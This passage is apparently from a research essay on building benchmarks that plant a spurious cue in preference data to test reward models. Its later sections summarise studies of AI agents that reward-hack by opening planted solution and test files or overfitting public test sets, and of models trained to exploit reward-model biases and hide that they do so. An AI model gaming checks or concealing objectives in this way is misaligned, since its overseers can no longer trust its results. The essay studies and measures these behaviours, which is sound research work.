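The rule that rewards length does worse on both reversed tests but better at selecting among ordinary answers, where length still correlates with effort. A validation study using those answers would conclude that the benchmark ranked the two rules in the wrong order. The length rule's flaw would appear once a policy learned to pad its answers.

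## How to make a planted confounder informative

A builder who plants a confounder in preference data has to choose a cue, its strength, the labels, the test sets and how much to tell participants. Every choice has drawbacks, which are easiest to see in a concrete benchmark.

### A worked specification

The builder takes 15,000 pairs of real answers for training and 2,500 for testing. As in the experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, a stated formula computes each answer's true reward from existing ratings, and the answer with the higher reward wins. The planted cue is a closing sentence that offers further help. In each pair, a program adds this sentence to the winner with probability ρ and otherwise to the loser. The other answer gets a neutral sentence of the same length, so that length doesn't become a second cue. Neither sentence affects the true reward. The builder trains reward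 models at ρ = 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.

These labels are more consistent than any human's. A builder who adds noise to them should still use the true reward to decide where to attach the cue. Otherwise the cue would carry information about the noise, as the extra fields may in Moya and colleagues' hotel task.

The test pairs come in three versions. In "like" data the cue favours the winner as often as in training, in balanced data it favours neither answer, and in reversed data it favours the loser with probability ρ. The table gives the accuracy of two rules. The first uses only the cue. The second is the best possible predictor of the training labels for a model that judges quality with 75% accuracy without the cue.

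| ρ | Cue only: like / balanced / reversed | Best predictor: like / balanced / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% / 50% / 50% | 75% / 75% / 75% |
| 0.7 | 70% / 50% / 30% | 79% / 71% / 63% |
| 0.9 | 90% / 50% / 10% | 91% / 58% / 25% |
| 1 | 100% / 50% / 0% | 100% / 50% / 0% |

The best predictor adds log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) to the log-odds of the answer with the cue, which is 0.85 at ρ = 0.7 and 2.20 at ρ = 0.9. This assumes that the evidence about quality is normally distributed and, for a given label, independent of the cue. A low reversed score therefore doesn't indicate that training went wrong. The model has learned the best rule for its training data, and the benchmark tests whether a method can find a rule that still works when the data changes.

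No single column is enough to show whether a model relies on the cue. On like data at ρ = 0.9, the cue alone scores almost as well as the best predictor. On balanced data, a score of 50% could come from following the cue or from guessing. On reversed data, a rule that always avoids the cue scores 90%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, a 2021 comparison of methods for keeping medical models accurate when conditions change, includes an example of this. Its reference model scored exceptionally well on the test environment, where the planted correlation was flipped, but relied completely on the flipped correlation.

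All three scores are weighted averages of the accuracy on pairs where the cue favours the winner and the accuracy on pairs where it favours the loser. For the best predictor at ρ = 0.9, these accuracies are 99% and 17%. The gap between them measures reliance on the cue, and a negative gap means the model has overcorrected. One balanced test set is enough to estimate both accuracies and calculate all three scores from them.

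With 2,500 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is at most √(0.25 / 2,500), or one percentage point. The gap is the difference in accuracy between two halves of 1,250 pairs each, so its standard error can reach two points. A test set with ρ = 0.9 would be much less efficient, because only 250 of its 2,500 pairs would have the cue on the loser.

### How strong to make the cue

The reward model trained at ρ = 0.5 is the reference. Its training data has the same answers and closing sentences but lacks the planted correlation, so any difference between it and the other reward models comes from that correlation or from chance.

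At ρ = 1, no training pair separates the cue from quality, so if a reward model does well on the reversed test, something other than the comparisons must explain it. Results in this setting can vary widely, as they did in the robot tasks of Hwang and colleagues. The setting is still worth running to measure prior preferences, but it shouldn't count towards a method's score.

A second training set that attaches the cue to the losing response instead gives another check on the base model's existing preferences. A base model already biased against offers of help will learn the cue less readily when it marks the winner and more readily when it marks the loser. Averaging over both directions removes much of this effect but nearly doubles the number of training runs.

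The choice between 0.7 and 0.9 is a trade-off between realism and sensitivity. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, answers with lists beat answers without them about two thirds of the time. Truthfulness and instruction-following have a natural correlation of 0.63, so if the differences between answers are normally distributed, the same answer is better on both about 72% of the time. So 0.7 is close to ordinary conditions. But at that strength, the best predictor loses only four points on balanced data, so a method that halved the loss would gain two. The standard error of the difference between two reward models' scores can be 1.4 points, or less if the models make similar errors on the same test pairs.

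At ρ = 0.9 the loss is 17 points, which leaves much more room to compare methods. The clinical comparison showed the same pattern with real training runs. Specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the planted correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than ordinary training on data without the correlation. A method could therefore do well on a benchmark with only ρ = 0.9 but make no difference at realistic correlation strengths.

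Raising ρ also reduces the number of counterexamples, which are pairs with the cue on the loser. With 15,000 training pairs, there are 4,500 counterexamples at ρ = 0.7 and 1,500 at ρ = 0.9. A builder can partly separate the effect of a higher ρ from the effect of fewer counterexamples by adding a run at ρ = 0.7 with 5,000 pairs, which also has 1,500 counterexamples. That run has less data about quality, so it needs its own 5,000-pair reference at ρ = 0.5.

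### Whether the test measures reliance on the cue

Image researchers have been planting spurious features for longer than reward-learning researchers have, and their benchmarks often rank methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background misleads bird classifiers, was the second worst on NICO++.

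One study of spurious-correlation benchmarks proposes three requirements for a benchmark. Ordinary training should do noticeably worse on some groups of examples than on others. Different methods should get different scores. The benchmark's results should also agree more closely with results from benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty than with results from those that don't. ImageNetBG, one of the benchmarks examined, failed all three. Under ordinary training, its accuracy varied between groups with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

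To judge which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues train a model twice, once normally and once with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compare how well the two explain the worst group in the test set:

K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model)].

A high K means that the spurious feature accounts for much of the difficulty. In Waterbirds, strengthening the correlation or obscuring the bird raised K, and obscuring the background lowered it. The difficulty therefore depends on how easily the model can learn the cue and the intended target, as well as on the strength of the correlation. In the specification, reweighting at ρ = 0.9 counts each counterexample nine times, but at ρ = 1 there are no counterexamples to reweight.

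Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that does best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. This rule gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. But it never beat the better of two simple averages by more than about one point, and on one dataset it did nearly eight points worse. K is probably more useful for describing a benchmark than for choosing a method.

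The third requirement also exposes a problem with overall scores on reward-model benchmarks. Malik and colleagues compared five evaluations across their 17 reward models and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, including 0.98 between the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, which crosses correctness with style. Three very poor reward models inflate all these figures, but an average that tracks general accuracy so closely gives little separate information about style. A planted benchmark's main result should be the gap between the two kinds of pair, with overall accuracy reported beside it.

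On many benchmarks meant to test robustness, models with higher accuracy on ordinary data also have higher accuracy on shifted data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and shows that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets audited in the paper still showed the pattern, which suggests that their shifts never made the spurious features harmful. That would weaken the pattern as evidence that spurious features do little harm in practice, which is how some researchers had interpreted it.

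The specification avoids this fault because the builder reverses the cue directly. The pattern can still appear if the models differ mainly in ability. Suppose one reward model's estimate of quality is 75% accurate and another's is 85% accurate, and both make the best use of the cue at ρ = 0.9. The second model scores higher both on data like the training data (93% against 91%) and on reversed data (54% against 25%), even though both rely heavily on the cue. Among models of equal ability, more reliance on the cue raises the score on data like the training data and lowers it on reversed data. A builder should therefore compare methods applied to the same base model.

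A negative relationship isn't conclusive either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one. The reference model at ρ = 0.5 helps settle such cases because it shares the noise and the irrelevant features but not the planted correlation.

Averages can also hide the damage. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched shifted test sets for coherent subsets on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary data had lower accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set. Because the subsets were selected for showing this effect, its size needs confirming on new examples. For preference data, the simplest precaution is to report results separately for prompt types chosen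 in advance.

### What participants know

A method that is told which feature to remove has an easier task than one that has to find it, and most remedies tested on planted preference data so far have had this advantage. Experiments with AI agents give an idea of its size. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left a folder containing the solution and tests in the workspace of 89 programming tasks and recorded whether agents opened the files. With no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning about unintended shortcuts reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Instructing an agent differs from debiasing a reward model, but the result shows that success against a named shortcut is weak evidence of success against an unnamed one.

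Results for informed and uninformed methods therefore belong in separate tables. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) similarly leaves ODIN, which targets only length, out of a comparison of general methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* belongs in the uninformed table because its training on ties is meant to counter unknown spurious features.

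Information can also leak through the validation data used to tune methods. Bell and colleagues selected models by accuracy on the worst group, which requires knowing the groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used validation pairs with the same correlation as the training data to decide when to stop training, which reveals nothing about the cue but favours models that use it. In the specification, uninformed methods should get only validation data with the same correlation as the training data. The drawback is that some of them will look worse than they would after tuning on a small balanced set, which a developer might well be able to collect.

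Participants can guess the planted cue even if it is kept secret, because earlier papers have tested length, lists, flattery, hedging and emojis. A method that removes all of these will do well on any benchmark that plants one of them. A stronger design is to pick the cue at random from a large collection after participants have submitted their code. As in the 2016 competition, the people who build the data should not enter their own methods. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the cue until the builder releases it, and the next round then needs a new one.

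A third way to score well is to exploit traces of how the builder made the data. If the same offer of help appears word for word in 15,000 answers, a method can find it by counting repeated phrases. Using many paraphrases of both closing sentences makes this harder. The builder should also pair answers by the same author or balance authorship across winners and losers, so that an author's style doesn't reveal the label. Either choice leaves fewer pairs.

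Trivial baselines show how much of the problem remains. Like the sorting rules that exposed flaws in simulated causal graphs, they should ignore the quality of the answer. They could pick the longer answer, choose by author, read only the last sentence, or judge the answers without the prompt. On balanced data, each should score close to 50%. If one scores 60%, the benchmark can still be useful, but a method has to beat 60% before its score means much.

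A single reward formula can favour one kind of method, as the reversal of rankings on IHDP showed, so the labels should come from at least two formulas. One formula might be a weighted sum of ratings, and another might require a minimum level of truthfulness before anything else counts. Random variation between training runs also matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models for each setting. If reversed accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the average of three runs would have a standard error of 1.7 points, more than the sampling error from 2,500 test pairs.

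The reference plus three other strengths, each planted in both directions, gives seven conditions. With five seeds, two families of base models and two reward formulas, the full design needs 140 training runs for every method. A smaller version would run all seven conditions with one family and one formula, then repeat only the reference and ρ = 0.9 with the other family and formula.

### Blind audits

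Hidden cues also allow a different test, in which auditors examine a finished model and try to work out what someone planted in it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit reward-model biases and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams that did not know the objective found it. The model had 52 planted biases, and some teams spent tens of hours on the search.

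Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later studies have used automated methods. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its original version on ordinary web text. It lists the words or word fragments whose scores rose most at each position, then counts which appear most often in these lists. One pass, with no hint about what to look for, produced words related to about a third of the 52 biases. Reward models don't predict words, so the method would need adapting. An auditor could score ordinary answers with both the reward model containing the planted confounder and its reference model, then look for what the answers with the largest score increases have in common.

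How easily auditors find a behaviour depends on what the builder planted and how they planted it. AuditBench has 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses matched the planted behaviour. It did best on versions that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, succeeding in 51.3% of attempts averaged over the tools. It did worst, at 22.2%, on versions that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and then received stronger training against confessing. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

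Auditors' success rate on one planted cue is a poor estimate of how they would do with another, and the best tools can also differ between biases. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors found a planted racial bias more easily than a planted age bias. Access to the model's internal workings helped them with the racial bias but hindered them with the age bias.

Auditors also report biases that nobody planted. *Distill to Detect* (2026) planted preferences for owls or the soft drink Fanta, but about a quarter of audit sessions concluded that a model favoured nuclear energy. If each session had an independent 25% chance of this false alarm, ten sessions would have a 94% chance of producing at least one. The study therefore counts how many independent sessions recover the same preference. A model can also have a real quirk from its earlier training. An auditor would be right to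 report it, but the benchmark would count the report as a mistake.

A blind audit of reward models could use the specification almost unchanged. Auditors would receive a mixture of models trained at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, without knowing which were which, and would have to name the cue or report that there was none. The false-alarm rate would be how often they reported a cue in the reference models, trained at ρ = 0.5. The audit would test whether people can discover a spurious feature, which a developer has to do before applying remedies that target a known one.

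### Planted tests find only what was planted

Several 2026 benchmarks plant shortcuts for AI agents and record whether they take them. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build prediction models for three kinds of synthetic data. In one, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the target is

y = a learnable function of the features + an offset for the entity + noise.

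In one task, the same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can estimate an entity's offset by averaging its training targets. This improves the public score but doesn't help on a hidden test set with new entities. In another task, the public test set contains near-copies of training rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so accuracy above 50% can come only from luck or fitting the public labels.

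Judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% when entities overlapped, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Scores on the hidden test set mostly support these verdicts. In the classification task, runs judged to be hacking scored a median of 25 percentage points lower on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.5 points for the others. However, the judges had seen the hidden scores, so this isn't an independent check.

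*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in text games and uses a program to detect when a model takes them, so no judge is needed. Averaged over 12 models, the share of runs with a hack ranged from 3.8% for tampering with an opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting a bug in the game. The models' ranking also depended on the type of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the solution in 7.2% and exploited bugs in 8%.

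In the programming version, every recorded hack is a real access to a planted file, but an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds, and many hacks may go uncounted. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs on existing benchmarks and found reward hacking in 314 of them. Most of the hacking exploited flaws already in the benchmark packages, and a monitor that watched only planted files would have missed those hacks.

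Each rate is a lower bound only for the environment where the researchers measured it. Prasad and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound on how often agents pursue such strategies when they are available. But a planted shortcut may be easier to find or more rewarding than those in ordinary work, so the rate in ordinary work could be lower. BaitBench's rate could also be too high even for its own tasks if the judges mistook honest runs for hacking.

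The same limit applies to reward models, since a model that resists the offer of help has not been shown to resist other cues. Planting several unrelated cues, each in its own dataset, at least shows how much results vary across cues.

### Closer to real preference data

The specification puts the cue in exactly one answer of every pair, but in real data both answers or neither may have it. If only 40% of pairs differ in the cue and ρ is 0.9 among those, a rule that follows the cue and otherwise guesses is right 66% of the time. Builders should report both ρ and the share of pairs that differ in the cue, because a rare cue with a strong correlation can give the same accuracy as a common cue with a weak one while leaving far fewer counterexamples.

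Real cues also occur together. Suppose a second cue, a friendly greeting, appears in the same answer as the offer of help 90% of the time and has no other connection with the label. At ρ = 0.9, the greeting agrees with the label in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. It gives a model no extra information about the label while the offer of help is available. If a method removes the offer, the greeting becomes informative, and a rule based on it scores 82% on data with the same correlations. Detecting a switch to the greeting requires a test set in which all four combinations of the two cues' positions are equally common.

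In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found such a switch during reinforcement learning. They trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

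They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from a switch to another bias or an overcorrection, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The difference appears only in the answers a policy produces after training on the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success. They advise optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

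This requirement is the hardest for the specification to meet, because its formula needs ratings and newly written answers have none. If each prompt has several rated answers, the builder can add the closing sentences to them at random, so that the cue no longer correlates with quality, and then let the reward model choose among them. Reinforcement learning would instead need a gold model or tasks with checkable answers.

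Some cues also matter in some contexts. For instance, users might ask what to do next in a fifth of the prompts, and the formula could then give weight to an offer of further help. A method that removed every effect of the cue would score about 50% on these prompts when the answers were otherwise equally good. Including them penalises indiscriminate removal, but the builder has to decide where the cue should count, and reasonable people may disagree.

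Adding all these complications at once would make a failure hard to explain. Poinsot and colleagues recommend starting with a simple simulation and adding one difficulty at a time, analyzing its effect before adding the next. Here the first version would have one cue in every pair. Later versions would make the cue rarer, then add the greeting, then include prompts for which the cue matters. Each would have its own reference at ρ = 0.5.
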